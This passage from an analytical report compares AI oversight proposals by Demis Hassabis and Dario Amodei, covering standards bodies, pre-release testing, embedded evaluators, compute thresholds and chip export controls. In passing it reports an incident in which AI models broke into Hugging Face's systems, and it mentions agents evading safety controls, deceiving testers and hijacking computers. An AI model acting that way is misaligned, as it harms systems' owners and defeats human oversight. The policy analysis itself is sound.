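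In 2025 he sounded less hopeful that governments would cooperate. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety, he told Axios (2025) that rules had "to be international" because nations would otherwise compete. He compared the problem to climate change and had no specific solution. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in "the final steps of AGI" kept him up at night. He wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they deploy them. In June, AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that he still thought cooperation was necessary but difficult in the current political climate.

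At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause on developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to stop, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and he described his old dream of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. His support depended on every company and country joining. Because Chang's question assumed the other companies' agreement, it left out the hardest problem, which is how each developer would know that the others had stopped. A pause on bigger models would also need a measure of size. Training compute is the obvious one, but Hassabis did not suggest it.

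In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which appears to date from spring 2026, Hassabis again called for an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency". According to the transcript on Versolexis, he envisaged AI safety institutes testing models against benchmarks for undesirable traits such as deception, and feeding their work into the international body. Models that passed might receive a certificate like the kitemark, a British quality mark for products. Governments would have final authority. Like the IAEA, the body would be international and technical, but its inspectors would examine finished models rather than the materials that went into them.

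In these interviews, Hassabis does not propose a compute threshold or call for data centre inspections. The audits he discusses are of AI systems. His clearest remark on chip policy is in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), where he calls American export controls on AI chips "fine" but says he would rather avoid political choices that lead to antagonism.

He talks about compute much more as a researcher. He told Stebbings that it was the biggest bottleneck in his own work, partly because larger models perform better and partly because researchers need it for experiments. A new algorithm that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so they have to test it at a reasonable scale. A threshold on the final training run would miss the experiments that made the run possible, so an oversight agency that wanted to know how fast a laboratory was advancing would need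 to look at its total compute.

### Why pooling compute is not enough

Chatham House points out that a CERN-like body for AI would need its own technical infrastructure, which could include data centres and high-performance computers. It could also let researchers from countries that lack computing resources take part. These are good reasons to build such a laboratory, but building it would not stop anyone else from building AGI.

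*CERN for AI*, from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a version for Europe that does not seek a monopoly. The laboratory's main mission would be to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy by pursuing several lines of research at once. In-house teams would work alongside programme directors free to fund outside groups, and the laboratory would collaborate openly with universities and industry. It would also scale up promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, which is why the plan sets aside €30–35 billion over three years for "competitive compute".

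That is a lot of money for a public laboratory. If half of it were spent on buildings, power and networking, the rest would buy more than half a million H100s at the $30,000 price used earlier. That cluster could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about half a day. But Perrigo estimated in 2025 that creating AGI would take hundreds of billions of dollars. On those figures, the European laboratory could do frontier research for a while but could not expect to stay ahead of the largest companies or make them wait.

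Pooling compute could give a joint laboratory a limited amount of time for safety work. Suppose four developers have equal clusters and three of them form a common laboratory. The laboratory then has three times as much compute as the remaining developer, so a training run that takes it two months would take the outsider six. The laboratory can spend the four months in between studying its new model before the outsider has one like it. If the safety work takes a year, the laboratory must either fall behind or move on before the work is finished.

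If an agreement restricts the outsider to a hundredth of the laboratory's compute, the same run would take the outsider 200 months, or nearly 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten this considerably. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, the outsider would catch up soonest by waiting about three and a half years and then training for about a year and a half, roughly five years in total. Restricting rivals' compute therefore delays them far longer than pooling does, though not indefinitely.

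Pooling compute may even speed up AI development. Hassabis told Stebbings that Google had combined its computing resources to build the biggest possible models, instead of having two or three versions around the company as before. He credited this and other changes with returning Google to the frontier. An international laboratory with several companies' chips could also move faster than any of its members had, unless its governing council decided to go slowly.

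If governments bought those chips new, the existing companies would keep their clusters and could continue as rivals. If the companies contributed their own chips, they would give up capacity that earns them money, and Hassabis could not make that decision for Google. As Perrigo observes, Google is one of the few companies with enough computing power to attempt AGI, which gives it leverage over him.

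Under a 2023 proposal, a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only facility in the world allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI, and it would be illegal to pursue AGI independently. To enforce this, governments would impose a global moratorium on AI that uses more than a set amount of computing power, a limit that supporters compare to international controls on uranium. Most AI research would continue as before, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe.

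Compute has a much larger role in MAGIC than in a CERN that only shares machines. MAGIC's compute limit defines what is illegal, so somebody would have to check that no country exceeds it, and governments would need to be willing to shut down clusters that do. In return, MAGIC's researchers could take as long as they needed without worrying that a competitor would overtake them.

A monopoly has serious risks of its own. Outsiders would have to trust the people running the facility, because no other laboratory could check their work or match their power. Anyone who stole the weights would have the most capable model in the world. The countries with the strongest AI industries would have the most to give up, and supporters of MAGIC have not shown how to persuade them.

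Hassabis has not called for a legal monopoly. His monitoring agency could create something close to one if it could stop unsafe projects and treated every attempt at AGI outside the joint laboratory as unsafe, but he has not said it should. At Davos he described a different route, in which all developers stop voluntarily and work together. No one would then need to take chips from a rival, but the companies would still own their clusters, so any of them could leave the agreement and restart training almost immediately. The others would want early warning of that, and monitoring activity on those clusters would be one of the best ways to get it.

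### The July 2026 framework

Hassabis next proposed a plan that the United States could begin alone. He published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, a month after the US government had used an export-control order to freeze access to Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

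Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers, that would answer to the federal government. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding. He told Axios that he wanted a majority of the board to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award in computer science. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have representatives.

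#### Who is covered

The body would choose benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The definition depends entirely on capability, not on training compute. The body would update the benchmarks as models improved, so that only frontier models qualified. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

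An advantage of this approach is that a model still qualifies if its developer finds a better algorithm and reaches the frontier with a tenth of the usual compute. A model that performs poorly does not qualify, however much compute it used. The drawback is that a new developer could complete a very large training run before the body had any reason to notice.

The same model may also score much better with good tools and more time on each problem, so a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could submit a poor result. Hassabis thinks companies would instead want the Frontier Lab label because it would carry prestige. This is plausible for companies that already advertise their benchmark scores, but less so for a government that wants to keep its project secret.

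The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and devote enough resources to safety research. These practices apply to the whole lab, so they could help protect a model even during training.

#### The 30-day review

At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests, such as checking whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. For AI agents, testers could look for attempts to get around safety controls and for signs of deception. They would also check that models produce human-readable reasoning.

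The body would develop its first tests with the companies' help and update them perhaps every three months. Over time, it would create tests the companies had not seen. Otherwise, they could train a model to do well on known questions without making it safer.

Once the tests had proved reliable, developers "could quickly" be required to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the American market. The voluntary start is the main difference from Amodei's plan. Axios reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day, while Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary reviews. Hassabis's approach gives the body time to find out whether its tests work, but it also lets companies ignore the body while its tests are least reliable and, perhaps, while risks are growing fastest.

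The review depends on a planned release, so a developer could use a model inside the company for months before the review applied. Hassabis lists control over "recursively self-improving systems" among the problems ahead, and an AI system that does AI research is most useful to its developer before anyone else has it. Asking for the model 30 days before release could be too late to catch this internal use.

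#### Compute for testing

Hassabis mentions compute only once in the framework. He says the body would need substantial funding, partly to provide "the necessary compute resources for large-scale testing". Compute is therefore part of the body's budget, and the framework does not mention a role for the body in tracking other organizations' compute.

Testing an AI agent can take a lot of compute, because testers must run the agent on many long tasks and repeat each one to see how its behaviour varies. Running 1,000 tasks ten times each, with every attempt occupying a server with eight H100s for an hour, would take 80,000 chip-hours. That is a little over 1% of what the 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example used, and would cost about $450,000 at the same cloud price. To finish in 30 days, the body would need about 110 chips running constantly. Searching for behaviour that appears only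 once in a million attempts would take far more compute.

The location of those chips affects the quality of the test. If the body ran a model on its own servers, the developer would have to hand over the weights, and the body would become an attractive target for thieves. If the tests ran on the developer's servers, the developer could keep the weights but might be able to see the secret questions. Hassabis wrote only that companies would share their models, which allows either arrangement.

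#### A coordinated slowdown

Hassabis added that the framework could become stricter if necessary, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Semafor said this could mean a mandated pause and linked it to "Plan A", a proposal from AI researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Hassabis did not say whether a company could refuse to slow down or who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

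A slowdown would require information that the rest of the scheme does not. Pre-release tests show what a model can do, but not whether its developer has already started training the next one. The body could require a longer gap between releases, which would be easy to check but would not affect models that stayed inside the company. It could also limit gains on benchmarks, but these are hard to predict before training.

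The body could check more directly by monitoring compute. Each company could report its large training runs in advance and let an auditor compare the reports with its computing records. The body could then cap the size of a run or the share of its chips a company used for training. Hassabis's framework would allow such a rule, but he did not propose one.

#### From American rules to international standards

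Hassabis wants the rules to cover frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. A foreign company that sells access to its model could have a strong reason to submit to testing, since it might otherwise lose American customers. Published weights are harder to control because Americans could download them from a foreign website even if no company offered the model in the United States.

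Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones. He told Stebbings that open-source developers usually take about six months to reproduce ideas from the frontier. If that delay holds, the standards body might discover a dangerous ability in a company's model about six months before it appears in an open one. This would give software companies and health authorities some time to prepare, though testing would not prevent the open model's release.

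Hassabis hopes that the American scheme will lead other countries to agree on shared standards. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and Amodei had already called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June. But the framework includes no treaty or procedure for making the American body international. Unlike Altman before the Senate in 2023, Hassabis does not use the chip supply as leverage. Foreign developers' incentive to comply would have to be access to the American market, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China in particular would listen.

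### The two designs compared

The CERN column below includes the monitoring agency and the forum of countries, because Hassabis meant the three institutions to work together.

| Question | CERN for AGI | Standards body |
|---|---|---|
| What does the body measure? | Benchmarks for traits such as deception in the most recent version; no stated way to find unsafe projects | Capability, on benchmarks that the body chooses and updates |
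| Who takes the measurement? | AI safety institutes that feed into an international agency | The standards body, with federal agencies, National Laboratories and outside auditors |
| What follows when a developer crosses the line? | No stated line for stopping a project; countries decide together how to use the technology | A review before release, at first voluntary; later, a test that the model must pass |
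| What happens to a party that refuses or cheats? | No stated penalty | Nothing specified at first; later, no access to the American market for an untested model |

The standards body is easier to set up and has a more believable penalty, but that penalty only affects developers that want to sell in America. The CERN plan concerns everyone who might build AGI, including states with no interest in selling it, so it has a much greater need for a way to find hidden clusters.

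### The companies start to build a standards body

The July framework won unusually broad support. Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk publicly praised it, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", Axios reported. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year and had already discussed the plan with the Trump administration, other AI companies and European officials.

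On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Hassabis had supported Amodei's call to slow AI development. The head of the Canadian company Cohere objected to such cooperation and accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

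*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details that The Information reported later that month. The three companies planned to launch the organisation, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its planned tasks do not include tracking chips or recording training compute, though auditors could check a company's computing records if the authority told them to.

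The companies originally wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis proposed. They decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had begun work.

Without the government's backing, there would be no step that made Hassabis's tests compulsory. Unlike a broker that FINRA expels, an AI developer could leave a private authority and continue selling its models. Stan reported that the companies had set out no enforcement powers. Customers might apply some pressure by refusing to buy uncertified models, much as Hassabis imagined with his kitemark, but they could not pressure a developer that kept its most capable model for its own use.

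## Dario Amodei: mandatory testing, chip controls and a slower frontier

Amodei wants a law that would require developers of the largest models to submit to outside tests and let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, neither of which a private standards authority can do. A compute threshold would decide which models need testing. Amodei also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to China and other rivals, using access to compute to put pressure on those states. He has argued for both policies since 2023 but has mostly kept them separate. The chip controls are not a penalty for developers that fail safety tests or for countries that break testing rules.

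### Compute as a trigger for testing

In July 2023, ten weeks after Altman, Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee. He recommended that new models pass a series of safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by government national security experts. He compared AI models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill people if designed or used badly. He acknowledged that the science of testing AI was immature and asked Congress to fund it.

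For the next two years, Anthropic's proposals were more modest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He had seen this happen at Anthropic. When the company set its voluntary safety requirements in advance, the least important ones could take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore backed laws, such as California's SB 53, that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

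By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence justified binding rules. Much of it came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. He proposed that every model above "a threshold of compute" undergo mandatory testing for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three

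The essay does not give a number for the threshold. Anthropic published two policy frameworks alongside the essay, one on regulating frontier AI and one on job losses, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. The frontier AI framework sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and adds a condition on the developer, so a large training run alone does not bring a company under the rule. SB 53 is similar in that its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

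A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low for 2026, though the European Union's AI Act uses the same figure. It is half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and the training run in the earlier example would reach it for about $39 million, which many companies far from the frontier could afford. The condition on the developer can spare some of them the cost of testing, but a company that does not meet the condition could train a dangerous model without any outside test.

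The low threshold also keeps the rule effective for longer. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and better algorithms halve the compute it requires each year. A developer could reach that ability with a run below 10²⁵ FLOP after between six and seven years. If the threshold were 10²⁶, a developer could get below it after a little over three.

Amodei's scheme uses compute only to trigger its requirements, and he does not say who would check the training compute that developers report. A developer well above the threshold could hardly deny it, since its very large clusters are widely known. A lesser-known company just above the threshold could more easily report a figure below it.

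#### Who tests, and what the government can do

Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency similar to the FAA or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second approach is known as regulatory markets. Private testers could probably hire specialists faster than an agency. But if developers choose and pay their own tester, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, so the success of this approach would depend on how closely the government inspected the testers.

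The government could then block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. Reversal is practical when a company runs the model in its own data centres, because it can switch off access, but is of little use once the developer has published the weights. Nearly all of the protection for open models would therefore have to come from testing before release.

Amodei wants the law to restrict this power to the four listed risks and to protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had a direct interest in such limits, because the government used export controls to freeze the company's most powerful models in the same month.

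Like Hassabis's 30-day review, the June plan does little about models that stay inside a company. It includes automated research among the risks to test for and requires strong security for model weights, but the government's main power is over deployment. A company could keep using a model internally after it failed the tests. Amodei first proposed a rule for internal use in November.

Amodei expects that tougher rules may become necessary, but he does not say what they would be, and he argues against writing them before the danger is clearer. In time, he writes, the most powerful systems may look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". This comparison is as close as the June essay comes to the IAEA. He is comparing nuclear material to AI systems, whereas an inspectorate on the IAEA model would have to start with the chips.

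### Chips as a lever between states

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the weights on companies' servers. He developed this into a foreign policy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI by protecting its own supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use the resulting military superiority as leverage, and would share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy.

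Amodei likened this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. That proposal led to the creation of the IAEA, partly because countries supplying nuclear material wanted assurance that recipients would not turn it into weapons. Amodei's coalition would also share a technology with military uses, but he did not propose an agency to check what recipients did with it.

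Anthropic's statement on the February 2025 Paris summit took a similar position, treating the chip supply chain as part of ensuring that democratic societies lead in AI. In a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. It argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

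In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei connected chips to safety as well as to power. He thought it unrealistic to expect democracies to stop developing AI, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But if democracies withheld chips and chipmaking equipment from those countries for a few years, they would gain time to build AI more carefully. China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years.

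In this argument, export controls support oversight even though no oversight body would run them. They would slow the competitor outside the rules so that those inside could follow the rules without falling behind. This buffer lasts only until the countries outside can make enough frontier chips of their own.

#### What a country would have to do to get chips

Amodei describes the coalition most fully in the June 2026 essay. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and spread the economic benefits of AI. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

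That phrase is the closest Amodei comes to making the supply of chips conditional on a set of rules. If the coalition's standards included his testing regime, a government would have to test its own developers' models to qualify for chips. Other countries would then have a reason to adopt the safety standard, much as Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023.

The connection is loose, though. Amodei lists coordination on safety as one of several goals, and he is firmest about a political condition, that members must reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties. He describes "coordination among sovereign states" in which each keeps full authority over its own affairs. No official would decide whether an applicant met the standards, and Amodei sets out no procedure for expelling a member that broke them.

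Suppose a member state buys 100,000 chips and tells the coalition that its developers test every large model. To confirm this, the other members would need to know where the chips are and which models are being trained on them. They would also need to find out if the state resold half the chips to a country outside the coalition. A chip registry would help them detect resale, and data centre inspections would help with both problems, but the essay proposes neither.

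Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's policy requests on China in November consisted of three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to confirm their location. The purpose of this tracking is to catch smugglers. The location data would go to the American government and would not show what anyone was training.

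### The call to slow down

Amodei's proposals up to June 2026 concerned how to test AI and who should have it. That summer he began to argue that developers should also build it more slowly.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Amodei signed it. The signatories say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which takes preparation because rival companies can slow down together only if they have already agreed what counts as slowing and how to check it.

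By September Amodei wanted to use the option. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was recursive self-improvement. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident did minimal economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

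Amodei had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023, because he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study, whereas current models do provide it. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

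His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
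3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

The steps do not have to happen in strict order. None of them, as Amodei states them, limits compute or requires anyone to measure it. The second step needs some measure of progress, and a cap on training compute would be one way to supply it, but he left the choice open. He also noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Companies that agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, and an agreement to train smaller models could look like an agreement of that kind.

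#### Support from other companies

Amodei published the essay on Saturday, 12 September. Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that independent evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also supported the call, as did Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Policymakers around the world had a more mixed reaction (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

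Within a single day, the leaders of several competing laboratories had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators, the easiest step for a company to take on its own. Agreeing to a general principle did not commit Altman or the others to a particular speed or to Amodei's position on Chinese access to chips.

#### What embedded evaluators could see

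Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Unlike outside monitors of compute, they would have an employee's access, so they could look up which jobs are running and ask the engineers about them. They could learn weeks in advance that a company was preparing a large training run, which neither Altman's shared tests nor Hassabis's 30-day review would reveal.

Evaluators could also use compute records without any new technology. A developer's own systems log how many chips each job uses and for how long. If the developer had promised to use no more than a third of its chips for training, an evaluator with access to those logs could add up the hours to check. Amodei does not list this among the evaluators' tasks, though it would fit his description of checking "safety practices and commitments".

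Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the companies pay them well, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check.

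The objection about legal force is a good one against a voluntary scheme, and Amodei partly accepts it. In his September essay he asked governments to require other companies to follow Anthropic's example, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of his principles for legislation. A legal right of access would stop a company from sending its evaluators away after an unwelcome report, but it would not settle who should pay them. A government levy on all frontier developers might be the simplest answer.

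#### How chip controls set the length of the slowdown

According to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei wrote in the September essay that American companies' slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. To protect the lead, he recommended selling China no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, tightening security at AI companies, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

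A simple example shows how much depends on the chips. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their rate of progress, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. After a year the lead is gone, because the Chinese have done twelve months' work and the Americans six. American developers have gained six extra months for safety work by reaching that point six months later than they otherwise would have.

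If chip controls hold Chinese progress to three-quarters of full speed, the same lead lasts two years and yields a full year of extra time. In general:

extra time = lead × (1 − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

where *a* is the American rate of progress and *c* the Chinese rate, each as a share of full speed. The formula applies while *c* is larger than *a*. On these numbers, the year or two that Amodei hopes for is out of reach unless something slows China as well.

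The formula leaves out some important factors. Chinese developers who learn from American models, through distillation or published research, would slow down somewhat if the Americans did, so the lead would last longer. But export controls do not cover the chips that China already has or makes itself.

The formula also assumes that a lead is a single quantity. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and working applications. Whether a country six months behind on a benchmark is open to military domination depends on which abilities it lacks and whether it can defend itself without them. Bauschard adds that the Chinese government might act first, perhaps against Taiwan, if it believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips,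 so such a conflict would also threaten the supply on which the American lead depends.

### The November principles

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. The timing was favourable, because Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders had joined the calls for an AI law, as reported by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. As Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an effective law would have at least five elements:

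1. **Risk assessment requirements** for developers.
2. **Testing and auditing**, which continues the June proposal.
3. **Embedded evaluators**, now as a legal duty.
4. **Speed limits** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier** of AI as a whole.

The list does not mention compute. The first two principles could keep the June threshold as their trigger. The fifth needs a measure of how fast the frontier is moving, and Anthropic has since questioned OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity.

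According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. A state could therefore set a lower compute threshold than Congress did, and a developer whose model fell below every threshold could still face a lawsuit.

#### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

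The fourth principle addresses the gap in the June plan by covering models that a company uses internally. After completing a frontier model, a developer would have to wait for a fixed period before using it to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also said it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

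A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about 50% longer. If AI models doing the research could build one in a month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, each improved by the one before. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26.

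Anthropic's own limit is therefore too short to prevent rapid self-improvement, though it gives evaluators two weeks to examine a model before it starts changing its successor. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the difference. A company gives up a lot if it waits three months and its rivals don't, whereas a law would delay them all equally.

The speed limit restricts what a company does with its chips but not how many it has. During the wait, a developer could continue its research with the previous model, and one with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments. The speed limit therefore caps the number of generations without limiting how much each one improves. A cap on research compute would limit those improvements more directly, but it would also slow safety experiments unless the law exempted them.

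The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers can update a model in small steps, and if each step counted as a minor revision, the waiting period might never begin. The definition could use training compute. For example, a model might count as new once its developer has added more than 10% to the compute used to train the last approved version. Evaluators embedded in the company could check that figure in its records and see which models its research staff were using.

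### What an agreement with China would have to add

In November, Amodei restated his third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House and China had agreed on in September. Because each side chooses what to report, a hotline can prevent misunderstandings but cannot show whether either side is keeping a promise. In a television interview that Shultz described, Amodei went no further than saying that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

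The answers to the four questions differ sharply between the domestic and international parts of his programme. The table combines the proposals from June, September and November 2026.

| Question | Domestic part | International part |
|---|---|---|
| What does the body measure? | Training compute, to decide which models need tests; then four kinds of risk, and a company's adherence to safety commitments and waiting periods | No agreed measure for a deal with China; the coalition controls exports of chips and chipmaking equipment |
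| Who takes the measurement? | A government agency or authorised private testers, with evaluators inside each company | National governments; no international inspectorate |
| What follows when a developer crosses the line? | Tests for a model above the compute threshold; a wait before a new model can improve the next one | No shared line |
| What happens to a party that refuses or cheats? | The government can block or reverse a release | Countries outside the coalition get no chips from it; no stated penalty for a member that cheats |

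Compute has a small role in the domestic part of Amodei's proposal, which is more complete than the international part. The international part relies heavily on compute but uses it to keep rivals behind. It gives neither China nor the United States a way to confirm that the other's companies have slowed down.

Embedded evaluators would be hard to use in an agreement between the United States and China. An evaluator with employee-like access sees a company's methods and perhaps its weights. Neither government is likely to give that access to people the other side trusts, especially if it regards AI as a military asset. Counting chips or checking how a data centre is using them would reveal much less, so an agreement with China would probably need compute monitoring even if an American law could work without it.

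How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would be enough, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) believes it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

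This disagreement affects the case for verification. By the earlier formula, the United States would have to hold Chinese progress to 55% of full speed, almost as slow as its own, to turn a six-month lead into five extra years at half speed. Export controls are unlikely to be that effective for that long. Chip controls might provide enough time if Amodei is right about how much researchers need. If Lifland is right, China would have to slow down by agreement, and both countries would need a way to check compliance.

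The United States could help to obtain such an agreement by offering to relax its chip controls in stages as China opened its data centres to inspectors who could verify its restraint. Amodei insists on keeping the controls, which rules this out for now. Under his June plan, China could get chips from the coalition by joining it, but it would first have to give up AI-powered repression. The Chinese government is much less likely to accept that than a limit on training runs.

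The Toda Peace Institute, replying to the June essay, argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It wanted the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, drawing on arms-control methods that work between rivals. It proposed that "a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition" have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body could check coalition members and non-members by the same rules, which Amodei's coalition cannot do. But it would need the United States and China to admit inspectors, a difficulty Amodei's coalition avoids only by excluding China.

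## Whether compute or capability should decide which models are covered

A body that oversees only frontier models needs a way to identify them. Amodei would start from training compute and Hassabis from benchmark scores. OpenAI was willing to use either in 2023, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed perplexity, which reflects both how much compute went into a model and how well the developer used it.

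### The case for a compute line

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before buying a single chip-hour. For most language models, a simple approximation is enough:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.)

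A compute rule can apply before there is a model to test. The number of chips and the length of the run give a second estimate of the total compute used in training. If the two estimates differ widely, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

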